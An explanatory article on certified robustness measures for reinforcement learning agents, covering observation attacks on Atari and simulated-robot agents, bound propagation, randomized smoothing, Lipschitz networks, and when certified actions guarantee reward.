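# Certified robustness measures for sequential decision agents and how they relate to reward

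## What is being attacked, and what is a certificate?

Certified robustness measures use proofs, rather than trial attacks, to describe how well a decision-making program withstands tampering with its inputs. The programs here are reinforcement learning agents, which try out actions and gradually come to favour those that earn more reward. Small changes to an agent's observations, often invisible to a person, can ruin its behaviour. Some measures show how often, or within what range of changes, the agent's action provably stays the same. Others measure or bound the total reward the agent still earns. Most of the evidence comes from Atari video games and simulated robots.

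### An agent and its game

One example is the Atari game Freeway, in which the player moves a chicken across several lanes of traffic before time runs out. After each crossing, the game puts the chicken back at the bottom. In the easier of two difficulty settings, a collision knocks it down one lane, according to *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018). *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the agent has three actions (up, down and nothing) and scores only by completing a crossing, which is worth one point.

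The state is the full situation in the game at one moment: the chicken's position and every car's position and speed. The observation is what the agent receives, in this case the screen. The original screen has 210 by 160 colour pixels. In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019) follow a common practice and give the agent the last four frames at a time, as grey images shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels.

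A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn an observation into an action. At each step the agent receives an observation and acts, and the game returns a reward and moves to a new state. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim as finding the actions that maximise expected reward over the long run.

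A deep Q-network, or DQN, builds its policy out of Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the agent's estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking it:

Q(s, a) ≈ expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes distant reward count for less. With γ = 0.99, the value that Fischer and colleagues use, a crossing 100 steps ahead adds about 0.37 to the Q-value instead of 1. The network outputs one Q-value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. After an episode, experimenters add up the points without discounting. If nobody interfered, that sum is the clean reward.

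### Changing what the agent sees

In ordinary play the observation matches the state, and many papers use the two words interchangeably. An attack on observations pulls them apart. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this setting a mathematical form that they call the state-adversarial Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the usual model of an agent's task, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action.)

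At each step, the game is in a true state s, and the attacker picks a false observation ν(s) from a permitted set B(s). The policy selects an action based on ν(s), but the game applies that action to s, which determines the reward and the next state. The attacker can't change the game's state or score directly, so it can only do harm by influencing the agent's action. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car with a slightly wrong GPS reading, which steers correctly for the reported position but hits a wall at its real one. Ilahi and colleagues classify attacks more broadly, by whether they target the state, the action, the model or the reward. Some researchers also study changes to the environment itself, such as a robot's mass.

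A toy example from Zhang and colleagues shows how much an attacker can reduce a policy's value by falsifying only its observations. The example has three states and two actions, and the best policy earns a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the attacker can present any state as any other, it can make this policy choose wrongly every time, which reduces its value to 0. A policy that flips a coin in every state has a value of 50 with or without the attacker, because it never uses the observation. Under attack, no policy in this example is best in all three states at once, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has such a policy.

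Real experiments allow the attacker much less. The perturbation budget, written epsilon or ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make to an observation. For images the usual rule is that no single pixel may move by more than ε:

B(s) = all images ŝ such that |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255 in whole steps, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 1/255, or about 0.004, therefore lets the attacker make each pixel one step brighter or darker. An 84 by 84 image has 7,056 pixels, and the attacker may shift all of them at once, each independently. A person would be unlikely to notice the change. Yet even if each pixel could only go down one step, stay the same or go up one step, there would be 3⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible images, a number with more than 3,300 digits, which is far too many to check one by one.

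For simulated robots, the budget applies to rescaled sensor readings and is often larger, such as 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper. Zhang and colleagues give the attacker a fresh budget ε at every step, while *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) spreads a single ε over the whole episode. Attackers with the same ε in two papers may therefore differ in strength.

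Changing each pixel by at most one brightness step (1/255) can make a standard DQN fail. Zhang and colleagues trained one that averaged 34 crossings in Freeway and won every game of Pong by the maximum score of 21. Against an attack that used the network's gradients to find damaging changes within that limit, the agent scored 0 in Freeway and −21 in Pong, the worst possible result. Fischer and colleagues had found a similar drop in Freeway a year earlier, from 33 to 0.

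### Attacks and certificates

A successful attack proves that harm is possible, but a failed attack proves very little, because a better search might have succeeded. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A gradient-based search with 200 steps and 10 random restarts failed to make the network misclassify an "eight". An exhaustive search within the same limit on changes to the image then found a change that made the network classify the digit as a "two".

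A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every change within the budget, including changes that nobody has tried. It gives no assurance about larger changes, and it applies only to the input it was computed for.

Certificates for neural networks first became common in image classification, where certified accuracy is a natural summary because each image has a correct label and is either certified or not. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report 65% certified accuracy at a budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. At 8/255 they report 36%, and a network with a specially designed architecture reaches 40%.

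Melis and colleagues also show how far certified accuracy can lie from accuracy under attack. They first trained a "teacher" network on attacked images, then used it to help train a "student" with certification in mind. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the results were:

| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| Student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |

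The teacher does better than the student on the first two measures, but its estimated score on the third is zero. That estimate comes from ten images, none of which the verification software could settle within 1,000 seconds, so it does not show that the teacher is fragile. For most images, the teacher's true robustness is unknown because no attack succeeded and no proof did either. The same is true of only about 3% of images for the student.

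Even certified accuracy only describes results on a test set. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) avoid the common term "certified defense" for training methods of this kind because, they say, such methods cannot provide certificates for unseen data.

### What an agent lacks

Much like a classifier, an agent's network takes in an image and ranks a few options, so the same proof techniques apply to a single frame. But agents lack two things that make certified accuracy easy to interpret for classifiers.

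The first is a correct label. Nobody has labeled the right move for each frame of Freeway, so researchers use the agent's own choice on the unaltered frame as a stand-in. Zhang and colleagues explicitly treat the action with the highest Q-value as if it were the correct class. A certificate then proves that the action will not change, but not that the action is good. For example, an agent that ignored the screen and always pressed "up" would be certified on every frame.

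The second is a fixed set of inputs. A classifier's mistake on one photograph does not change which photograph it gets next. In Freeway, a single wrong move puts the chicken in a different lane, in front of a different car, and changes every later frame the agent sees. Errors can therefore compound, or they can have little lasting effect, as when the chicken loses a moment but still completes the crossing. Counting changed actions does not distinguish between these outcomes. Li and colleagues say this dependence between steps is why certifying an agent is much harder than certifying a one-step prediction.

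Researchers have nonetheless adapted the image measures to agents. The action certification rate is the share of steps at which the action provably stays the same, and the provable invariance region is the largest range of input changes that provably leaves the action the same. Both require a method for proving properties of a network's outputs over a whole range of inputs.

### Bound propagation

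The usual method is bound propagation. It passes a range for each pixel through the network, rather than a single image, and calculates lower and upper bounds for every number the network computes, layer by layer. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, needs only basic arithmetic.

Suppose a neuron has two input pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4. It computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5 and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative (a rule called ReLU). Without an attack, it outputs 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. With an attack budget of 0.1, x₁ can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The sum is lowest when x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.5, which gives 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.2. It is highest when x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, which gives 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.8. After ReLU, the neuron's output must lie between 0 and 0.8.

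Gowal and colleagues compute the same ranges for a whole layer at once by tracking the middle of each range and its half-width. The middle passes through the layer as usual, and the new half-width is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight. Here the middle is 0.3 and the half-width is (2 + 3) × 0.1 = 0.5, so the range is again −0.2 to 0.8. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

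For this single neuron the limits are exact, since the attacker can reach both ends. In the next layer, the limits can become too wide. Suppose the network contains a second neuron identical to the first, and a later neuron subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0. Interval arithmetic uses only the two ranges, each from 0 to 0.8, and does not account for the two values rising and falling together. It combines the highest value of one with the lowest value of the other and returns a range from −0.8 to 0.8. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a similar example with x + (−x), which is always 0 but gets a range from −1 to 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. Such overestimates accumulate across the layers of a deep network.

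The limits can be too wide but never too narrow. For an image, the proof succeeds if the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limits for all other classes, as set out in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021). For an agent, the chosen action replaces the correct class. If the limits pass this test, the certificate is sound. If they overlap, the input may be vulnerable, or the limits may just be too wide.

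Tighter methods require more computation. Exact verification can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Zhang and colleagues use an intermediate method that takes a few times as much computation as running the network. Gowal and colleagues found that interval limits are often loose for an arbitrary network, but that a network can adapt during training until they become tight. A low certified score may therefore partly reflect the network's training, and not only how easily an attacker could mislead it.

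### Four agents that recur

Much of the Atari evidence compares the same few agents:

- Standard DQN learns Q-values in the ordinary way, with no protection against attack.
- RS-DQN, from Fischer and colleagues, trains a normal Q-network alongside a separate "student" network. The student learns to copy the Q-network's choices, receives the robustness training and plays the game.
- SA-DQN, from Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty during training when a change within the budget could lift another action's Q-value above, or too close to, that of the chosen action. One version looks for such changes with an attack, and another uses bound propagation.
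- RADIAL-DQN, from Oikarinen and colleagues, penalises overlap between the certified Q-value range of the chosen action and those of the others. The penalty is heavier the worse the other action is, so a swap between two almost equally good moves costs little.

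## How are the action certification rate and the provable invariance region computed?

Researchers repeat the bound-propagation proof for each frame the agent sees and summarise the results over the whole game. For the action certification rate (ACR), they fix one budget and count the steps at which the proof succeeds. For the provable invariance region, they vary the budget on each frame to find where the proof starts to fail, and usually report the average.

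### Counting certified steps

Zhang and colleagues measure the ACR over 50 episodes. The agent plays, and the experimenters keep the observation from every step. For each observation s, bound propagation gives a lower limit L(s, a) and an upper limit U(s, a) on the Q-value of each action a. If a* is the action the agent chose, the step counts as certified when

L(s, a*) > U(s, a) for every other action a

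and the rate is

ACR(ε) = certified steps ÷ all steps

A step fails certification if the agent rates even one other action close to the chosen one, however low it rates the rest, and even if that other action would have been just as good.

Suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 5.0 and its closest rival has 4.2. Each brightness step added to the budget lowers the chosen action's lower limit by 0.4 and raises the rival's upper limit by 0.3:

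| Budget | Chosen action, lower limit | Rival, upper limit | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.2 | yes |
| 1/255 | 4.6 | 4.5 | yes |
| 2/255 | 4.2 | 4.8 | no |

The overlap at 2/255 may exist only because the limits are loose. The chosen action's lowest value and the rival's highest value may come from two different images, but the attacker can show only one image at a time.

Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by directly computing an upper limit on the difference Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) for each rival action a, over all permitted images ŝ. The step passes if that limit is zero or less for every rival.

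The advantage is easiest to see in a "dueling" network, a common design for Atari agents. It computes each Q-value from an estimate of how good the state is, which all actions share, and an estimate of how much better or worse each action is than the rest. Suppose the shared part accounts for 0.2 of each limit's movement in the example. Separate limits allow the shared part to fall for the chosen action while it rises for the rival, which is impossible. Subtracting the Q-values before computing limits cancels the shared part. The gap of 0.8 then shrinks by at most 0.3 per brightness step instead of 0.7, so the same frame also passes at 2/255. Because the shared part cannot change which action ranks highest, Fischer and colleagues apply RS-DQN's robustness training only to the part that compares actions.

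### Were the recorded games free of attack?

An attacker who changes an agent's actions also changes which states the agent reaches, so it matters whether the games were recorded under attack. Fischer and colleagues' scores indicate that theirs were not. In their certification test, the standard DQN averaged 33.00 in Freeway and 9,406.67 in Road Runner, a chase game. It had exactly the same averages in their test without attacks, but scored 0 in both games under attack.

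Zhang and colleagues define the ACR in terms of actions "during rollout", meaning while the agent plays, but do not specify whether an attacker is present. They probably mean play without attacks, because they list separate rewards with and without attacks but only one ACR for each agent.

If an agent's ACR is 100%, no attack within the budget could have changed any of its actions in those games, so the distinction doesn't matter. It does matter for SA-DQN in Road Runner, where Zhang and colleagues report an ACR of 47.5%. An attacker could lead that agent into states that never appear in an attack-free recording, and the ACR doesn't cover those states.

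### Searching for the largest region

In the example with separate limits, the invariance region ends where the two limits meet. If k is the budget in brightness steps, then

5.0 − 0.4k = 4.2 + 0.3k, so k = 0.8 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.14

and the region is about 1.14/255.

In a real network, the limits bend as ε grows. The neuron in the earlier example computed 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5 and replaced negative results with zero. Its sum is 0.3 without an attack and can move by up to 5ε in either direction, so the output's lower limit falls steadily until it reaches zero at ε = 0.06 and stays there. For a neuron with the same weights but a sum of −0.3, the upper limit stays at zero until ε reaches 0.06 and then rises. Every such neuron adds a bend to the limits of the layers after it, and an Atari network has thousands of neurons.

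Fischer and colleagues therefore find the edge by binary search. They look for the largest ε between 0 and 1 that still certifies the action, halving the remaining range up to 20 times. For a frame with a region of 1.14/255, or about 0.00448, the search could run as follows:

1. It tries 0.5, which would let the attacker change each pixel by half the full brightness range. The proof fails.
2. It tries 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The proof keeps failing until the eighth attempt, at 0.0039, where it succeeds.
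3. The edge must now lie between 0.0039 and 0.0078. The search tries the middle, 0.0059, and fails, then 0.0049, and fails again, then 0.0044, and succeeds.

After 20 halvings, the remaining uncertainty is about a millionth of the brightness range, or 0.0002 brightness steps. The method works because the intervals can only widen as the budget grows, so if certification fails at one budget, it also fails at every larger one.

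Fischer and colleagues multiply the result by 255 and average it over 15 plays of each game. For RS-DQN, the averages range from 1.075 in Pong to 2.028 in Freeway, while the standard DQN never exceeds 0.001. They trained RS-DQN with a budget that grew to 1/255, or 1 on this scale, so most of its averages are not far above its training budget.

Because the limits can be loose, the nearest image that changes the action may be much further away than the edge of the region. If an attacker can change brightness only in whole steps, a region of 1.14/255 protects against exactly the same images as a region of 1/255.

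### A certified radius from added noise

Another way to prove that an action will not change is to alter how the agent makes decisions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, start with a trained Q-network and build a smoothed policy from it. At each step, the policy makes many copies of the observation, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and averages the Q-values that the network gives them:

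Q̃(s, a) = average of Q(s + Δ, a) over random noise Δ

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The policy takes the action with the highest average value over the noisy copies. Averaging limits how fast this value can change, because a small shift by the attacker barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies.

This makes it possible to calculate a certified radius, which is a size of change that provably leaves the smoothed policy's action the same. Let a₁ be the best action, a₂ the runner-up, and V_min and V_max the lowest and highest Q-values allowed. The radius is

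r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)], with pᵢ = (Q̃(s, aᵢ) − V_min) ÷ (V_max − V_min)

Here pᵢ is the smoothed value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The function Φ⁻¹ gives the point that has a fraction pᵢ of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, and 42% lies to the left of −0.202, so Φ⁻¹(0.42) = −0.202.

The proof relies on the fact that σΦ⁻¹(p) can never change by more than the size of the attacker's change to the observation. For the two actions to swap places, this value must fall for the top action and rise for the runner-up until they meet. Each value can move by at most the size of the attacker's change, so that change must be at least half the original gap, which explains the factor of ½.

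Suppose the smoothed values are again 5.0 and 4.2, the allowed range is 0 to 10, and σ is 0.1. The rescaled values are 0.5 and 0.42, and the radius is 0.05 × 0.202, or about 0.010.

That number is not directly comparable with a per-pixel budget, because Wu and colleagues measure a change by its overall length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A change of one brightness step to all 7,056 pixels of an 84 by 84 image has a length of 84/255, or about 0.33. A radius of 0.010 would cover a change of about 2.6 brightness steps to a single pixel, but it is far too small to cover a one-step change to every pixel.

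The true average over all possible noise is also out of reach, so the policy has to estimate it from a limited number of samples. Wu and colleagues allow for the error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. With m samples and an accepted error probability of α for each estimate, the allowance is

(V_max − V_min) × √(ln(1/α) ÷ 2m)

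An allowance for sampling error is subtracted from the best action's value and added to the runner-up's before the radius is computed. In the example, 10,000 samples and α = 5% give an allowance of 0.12 for each value, which cuts the radius from 0.010 to 0.007. With fewer than about 940 samples, the two allowances would exceed the gap of 0.8 between the values, and there would be no certificate. The resulting guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, whereas a guarantee from bound propagation has no such chance of error.

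A Q-network's output range, from V_min to V_max, is not known in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from sample games and clip any output outside it. The smoothed policy also uses the clipped values, so a poor estimate can make the radius smaller but cannot make the proof wrong.

A larger σ adds more noise, which makes the smoothed values change more slowly but also blurs the observation and can bring the values of the top two actions closer together. Wu and colleagues use σ up to 1.0 in Freeway, which tolerates heavy noise, while in Pong a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suits almost all the agents they test.

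Their counterpart to the ACR is the certified ratio, the share of steps with a radius of at least r. It describes only the smoothed policy. Someone who certifies an agent this way and then runs the original network without the noise has no guarantee. (Wu and colleagues also use noise to bound total reward, through separate procedures.)

### Networks that cannot change faster than their inputs

SortRL, the method introduced in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024), builds the limit into the network, so that an action's score can never change by more than the largest change to any pixel. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no score does either. Such a function is called 1-Lipschitz.

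Each neuron in the network does four things. It adds a constant to each of its inputs, removes any minus signs, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and takes a weighted sum with the fixed weights

(1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ², …

where ρ is at least 0 and less than 1, so the weights never add up to more than 1. Adding the same constants to two sets of inputs does not change the distance between them. Removing minus signs and sorting cannot increase the largest difference, and neither can a weighted sum of this kind. A network made only of such steps has the same property from end to end.

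The certificate then needs only the difference between the two highest scores, which Nie and colleagues call the margin. Within a budget of ε, the best score can fall by at most ε and the runner-up can rise by at most ε. The action is therefore safe if

margin ≥ 2ε

and the invariance region is at least half the margin. If the two best scores are 0.310 and 0.298, the margin is 0.012 and the region is at least 0.006, or about 1.5/255. The step counts as certified at 1/255 but not at 2/255.

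Computing this takes a single ordinary run of the network, with no search or noise. The same shortcut would fail for a standard DQN, because multiplying all its outputs by 100 would make its margins 100 times as wide without stopping any attack that worked before. SortRL's design prevents this inflation. Its network is trained to copy an ordinary agent's choices and to produce wide margins, so its scores don't estimate future reward.

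Half the margin is only a guaranteed minimum, because the real region is larger if the scores change much less than the design allows.

### Limits for continuous actions

None of this works directly for a simulated robot, whose action is a set of motor commands that can take any value in a range. Almost any change to its sensor readings will alter a command slightly, so a strict ACR would be close to zero for nearly every agent. Zhang and colleagues instead prove a limit on how far the action can move. For a policy π, they compute a number U(s) such that

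‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ ≤ U(s) for every permitted observation ŝ

The double bars stand for the size of the difference between two actions. Bound propagation gives a lower and an upper limit for each motor command, and these limits also bound the size of that difference. A simple summary is the average distance between a command's two limits. Commands range from −1 to 1, so an average distance of 2 would mean that the limits exclude no possible command.

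Zhang and colleagues report this average for DDPG, a training method whose network outputs the motor commands directly, and for SA-DDPG, which adds a penalty for large changes in the action:

| Simulated task | Budget | Standard DDPG | SA-DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2 | 1.386 | 0.057 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 1.448 | 0.025 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 0.3 | 0.992 | 0.787 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | 1.054 | 0.142 |
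| Walker2d | 0.05 | 0.821 | 0.050 |

In Hopper, each SA-DDPG command under attack provably stays within a band that averages about 1% of the full range, compared with more than 70% for standard DDPG. If anything, this comparison favors standard DDPG, because Zhang and colleagues computed its bands with CROWN, a much tighter method than the simple interval limits they used for SA-DDPG.

Some robot agents, such as those trained with PPO, another common method, draw each action at random from a bell curve whose centre the agent computes. For these agents, Zhang and colleagues put an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. When only the centre of the curve can move, the divergence is half the square of the distance it moves, measured in standard deviations. For Hopper, the limit is 32.16 with standard PPO, which corresponds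 to a shift of about eight standard deviations. With SA-PPO, which penalises such shifts, it is 0.123, or about half a standard deviation.

This kind of limit has no natural threshold for passing, because the same small nudge may be harmless while a robot stands still but harmful while it lands from a jump.

### What the numbers depend on

The ACR and the invariance region are two summaries of the same proofs. A step counts towards the ACR at budget ε if its region reaches at least ε. Plotting an agent's ACR against the budget therefore gives a curve that starts high and falls as the budget grows. If every step counts equally, the average region is the area under that curve.

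The average region can exceed one brightness step even when some time steps have smaller regions. Suppose four time steps have regions of 1.9, 1.9, 1.6 and 0.1 brightness steps. Their mean is 1.375, but the ACR at 1/255 is only 75%, because the last one fails. Fischer and colleagues report a similar mean, 1.373, for RS-DQN in the game Bank Heist. They interpret averages above 1 as meaning that the network will provably select the same action if every pixel changes by one brightness step. This is true of each frame whose own region is above 1, but not necessarily of all frames.

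A low average is more informative. No region can be negative, so the ACR at 1/255 cannot exceed the mean region measured in brightness steps. The standard DQN's mean of 0.001 in Bank Heist implies that fewer than 0.2% of its time steps would pass at 1/255.

When games differ in length, the ACR can also depend on whether it is averaged over steps or over games. If half the steps pass in a 100-step game and all of them pass in a 900-step game, pooling the steps gives an ACR of 95%, while averaging the two games' rates gives 75%.

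The same stated budget may also cover different amounts of input. Fischer and colleagues let the attacker independently change all 28,224 pixel values in the agent's four input frames. SA-DQN and SortRL receive one frame at a time, so a budget of 1/255 applies to 7,056 values.

The ACR can depend heavily on how tight the limits are. For perturbations of up to 1/255, the version of SA-DQN that Zhang and colleagues trained with bound propagation has an ACR of 100% in Pong and Freeway. The version they trained with attacks has an ACR of zero in all four games they tested, though a tighter method might certify some of its steps.

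The rate also depends on which states are tested. Wu and colleagues found that the certified radius in Pong rises and falls periodically for every agent they tested. They suggest that agents are more "confident" at certain moments, such as when the ball is flying towards the paddle. A recording with more of those moments would give the same network a higher rate. Each agent also generates its own recording, so two agents' rates usually cover different frames. Zhang and colleagues point out that games begin from random starting conditions, which are too numerous to check one by one. Even a rate of 100% therefore applies only to the games they recorded.

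These choices make it risky to compare figures from different papers. For SA-DQN in Road Runner at 1/255, Zhang and colleagues report an ACR of 47.5%, while Nie and colleagues list 60.2%. The agent's clean reward also differs (44,638 in one paper and 45,870 in the other), so the two rates probably come from different episodes and perhaps from different trained networks.

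## When do certified actions guarantee the reward, and when do they not?

Certified actions guarantee the reward when the proof covers every step of an episode and nothing in the episode happens by chance. An attacker within the budget then cannot change the score. If the episode involves chance, the proof has to cover every state the agent could reach. If even one step lacks a certificate, the agent may lose none, some or all of its reward, and the action certification rate (ACR) does not show how much.

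### When every step passes

If the game is deterministic and every step of the clean episode has a certificate, an attack on observations cannot change the score. The attack does not change the game itself, so the attacked episode begins in the same state as the clean one. Because the first step is certified, the agent takes the same action whatever the attacker shows it, and the game gives the same reward and moves to the same second state. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so both episodes have the same states, actions and rewards.

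Zhang and colleagues draw this conclusion for SA-DQN in Pong, where every recorded action passed, but only for "the specific initial conditions" of the test. Wu and colleagues state that in a deterministic environment, the score cannot change as long as the budget is below the smallest certified radius in the episode. The average radius cannot be used instead. In the earlier example, the four regions average 1.375 brightness steps, but the guarantee for the whole episode ends at 0.1, the size of the smallest region.

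A certificate covers every permitted change, however the attacker chooses it, so the attacker gains nothing by knowing the network, planning ahead or saving its effort for one moment.

The same reasoning gives a partial guarantee when only the opening steps of an episode are certified. The attacked game matches the clean one until the first uncertified step, so the agent earns the same reward up to that point. The agent can't lose points in Freeway, so it is guaranteed at least ten if the first uncertified step comes after its tenth crossing. In Pong, the opponent's points count against the agent, so the agent can still lose an early lead.

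Certificates based on added noise each have a small chance of being wrong, and these chances add up. The method of Wu and colleagues uses two estimates per step, or 2,000 in a 1,000-step game. All of them hold with 95% confidence if each has an error probability of at most 0.05 ÷ 2,000, or 0.0025%. Under Hoeffding's inequality, lowering the error probability from 5% to 0.0025% takes about 3.5 times as many noise samples per step, with the same allowance for sampling error.

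### Games with an element of chance

A recorded episode shows only one way the game could have gone. Suppose the cars in Freeway appeared at random. The attacked game would still match the clean one if the cars were the same in both, but other cars would lead the agent into uncertified states. To guarantee the expected reward, every state the agent can reach in clean play needs a certificate. States it could reach only by choosing other actions do not need one, because the attacker cannot change its action in a certified state.

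Checking every reachable state is impractical for Atari games with random starts, but a sample of games can support a statistical guarantee. Suppose every step is certified in 50 independent games, as it was for SA-DQN in Pong. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 5.8% of all possible games contain an uncertified step, because if the share were higher, the chance of seeing none in 50 games would be below 5%. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so an attacker can take at most 42 points from any one game. It can therefore lower the average score by at most 0.058 × 42, or about 2.4 points.

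This calculation gives a guarantee only if every action is certified in at least some games, which a high ACR does not ensure. SA-DQN's ACR in Bank Heist is 98.4%, but if the uncertified actions are spread across games, every game may contain several, and the calculation then gives no guarantee.

### Agents that see or remember the past

So far we have assumed that the agent's action depends only on the current observation, as it does for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, which see one frame at a time. An agent that receives the last four frames also receives the attacker's earlier changes, because three of those frames come from previous steps. A certificate that covers changes only to the newest frame therefore doesn't guarantee this agent's action when the earlier frames have also been changed.

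Fischer and colleagues allow independent changes to all four frames, which is enough for the guarantee to hold. If no action has changed so far, the true frames are the same as in the clean game, and the proof covers the attacker's versions of them. The test may be stricter than necessary, since an attacker who altered a frame one step ago may have no chance to alter it again.

Networks with a longer memory are harder to certify. A recurrent network's memory is a set of numbers that it carries from each step to the next. An attack can shift these numbers without changing any action at first, but the shifts can build up until an action changes. A proof would have to track the range of values the memory could take throughout the episode, and that range can widen at every step. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the policy and the attacker respond only to the current state.

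### Checking during play

An operator could also compute a certificate for each frame as it arrives, even though the agent sees only the altered frame. If the alteration is no larger than ε, the true frame lies within ε of the altered one. A certificate of radius ε centred on the altered frame therefore proves that the agent is taking the action it would have taken on the true frame.

When the check fails, an agent still has to act. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contrasts this with classification, where a certificate can add a label such as "unsure" to a prediction. The paper's method computes the lowest Q-value each action could have within the budget and takes the action for which that value is highest.

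A certified lower limit on a Q-value does not guarantee that much reward, because it bounds the network's estimate of future reward, which may be too high. Oikarinen and colleagues found that SA-DQN consistently overestimated its Q-values during an episode of Freeway. A Q-value also estimates the reward if the agent is not attacked after the current step, so it leaves out the damage from later attacks.

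### A bound for actions that can change

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem for policies whose actions may change to some extent. It measures the change by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. Suppose an agent goes up with probability 0.7 on the true frame and 0.6 on the altered one, and otherwise stays put. The distance is then 0.1. For every starting state, the theorem gives

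loss of value under the worst attack ≤ α × D

where D is the largest distance that any permitted observation can cause in any state, and

α = 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max

Here R_max is the size of the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single step can bring.

With γ = 0.99, the fraction is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,900, so α is 19,802 times R_max. No real loss can be that large. If every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, the discounted total lies between −100 and 100 times R_max, and the most an agent can lose is 200 times R_max. The theorem therefore rules something out only if D is below 200 ÷ 19,802, or about 1%. The threshold depends heavily on the discount factor:

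| Discount factor γ | α ÷ R_max | Largest possible loss ÷ R_max | D must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 182 | 20 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 19,802 | 200 | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 1,998,002 | 2,000 | 0.1% |

The constant grows so fast because it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice, and this factor is 100 when γ = 0.99. An attacker can change actions for about 100 steps before discounting makes reward negligible, and each change can affect reward for about 100 more.

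A DQN always takes its top action, so the distance in a given state is 0 if no permitted image changes that action and 1 if any does. A single state with distance 1, even one the agent never visits, makes the bound 19,802 times R_max, almost a hundred times the largest possible loss. If the distance is 0 in every state, the bound is zero, the same result as the step-by-step argument.

The theorem is not much more useful for the simulated robots. In Hopper, SA-PPO's certified shift of about half a standard deviation corresponds to a distance of about 0.2. The bound is then nearly 4,000 times R_max, or about 20 times the largest possible loss. DDPG outputs one exact command, so any shift gives a distance of 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to a version of the policy with random noise added to its commands. They use the theorem mainly to justify the penalties in their training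 methods, which does not require a tight bound.

### Averaging over the steps of clean play

The theorem depends on the single worst state. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, studied how removing connections from an agent's network affects its robustness. They note that worst-case bounds "can be overly pessimistic" and replace the maximum over all states with a weighted average over the states visited in clean play. Step t, counting from t = 0, has a weight of (1 − γ)γᵗ, so later steps count for less.

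For a DQN, their result implies that

expected loss ≤ α × weighted share of steps at which the action can change

The weighted share of uncertified steps is at least as large as the last term, so it can replace that term. This is the closest formal link between a measure like the ACR and reward. However, the average is over all possible clean games, not only the recorded ones.

Because of the weights, an earlier failure allows a larger loss. With γ = 0.99, the first step has a weight of 1%, and a failure there allows a loss of 198 times R_max, which is almost everything. Step 500 has a weight of about 0.0066%, and a failure there allows a loss of only about 1.3 times R_max. The bound rules nothing out unless more than 99% of the weight falls on certified steps.

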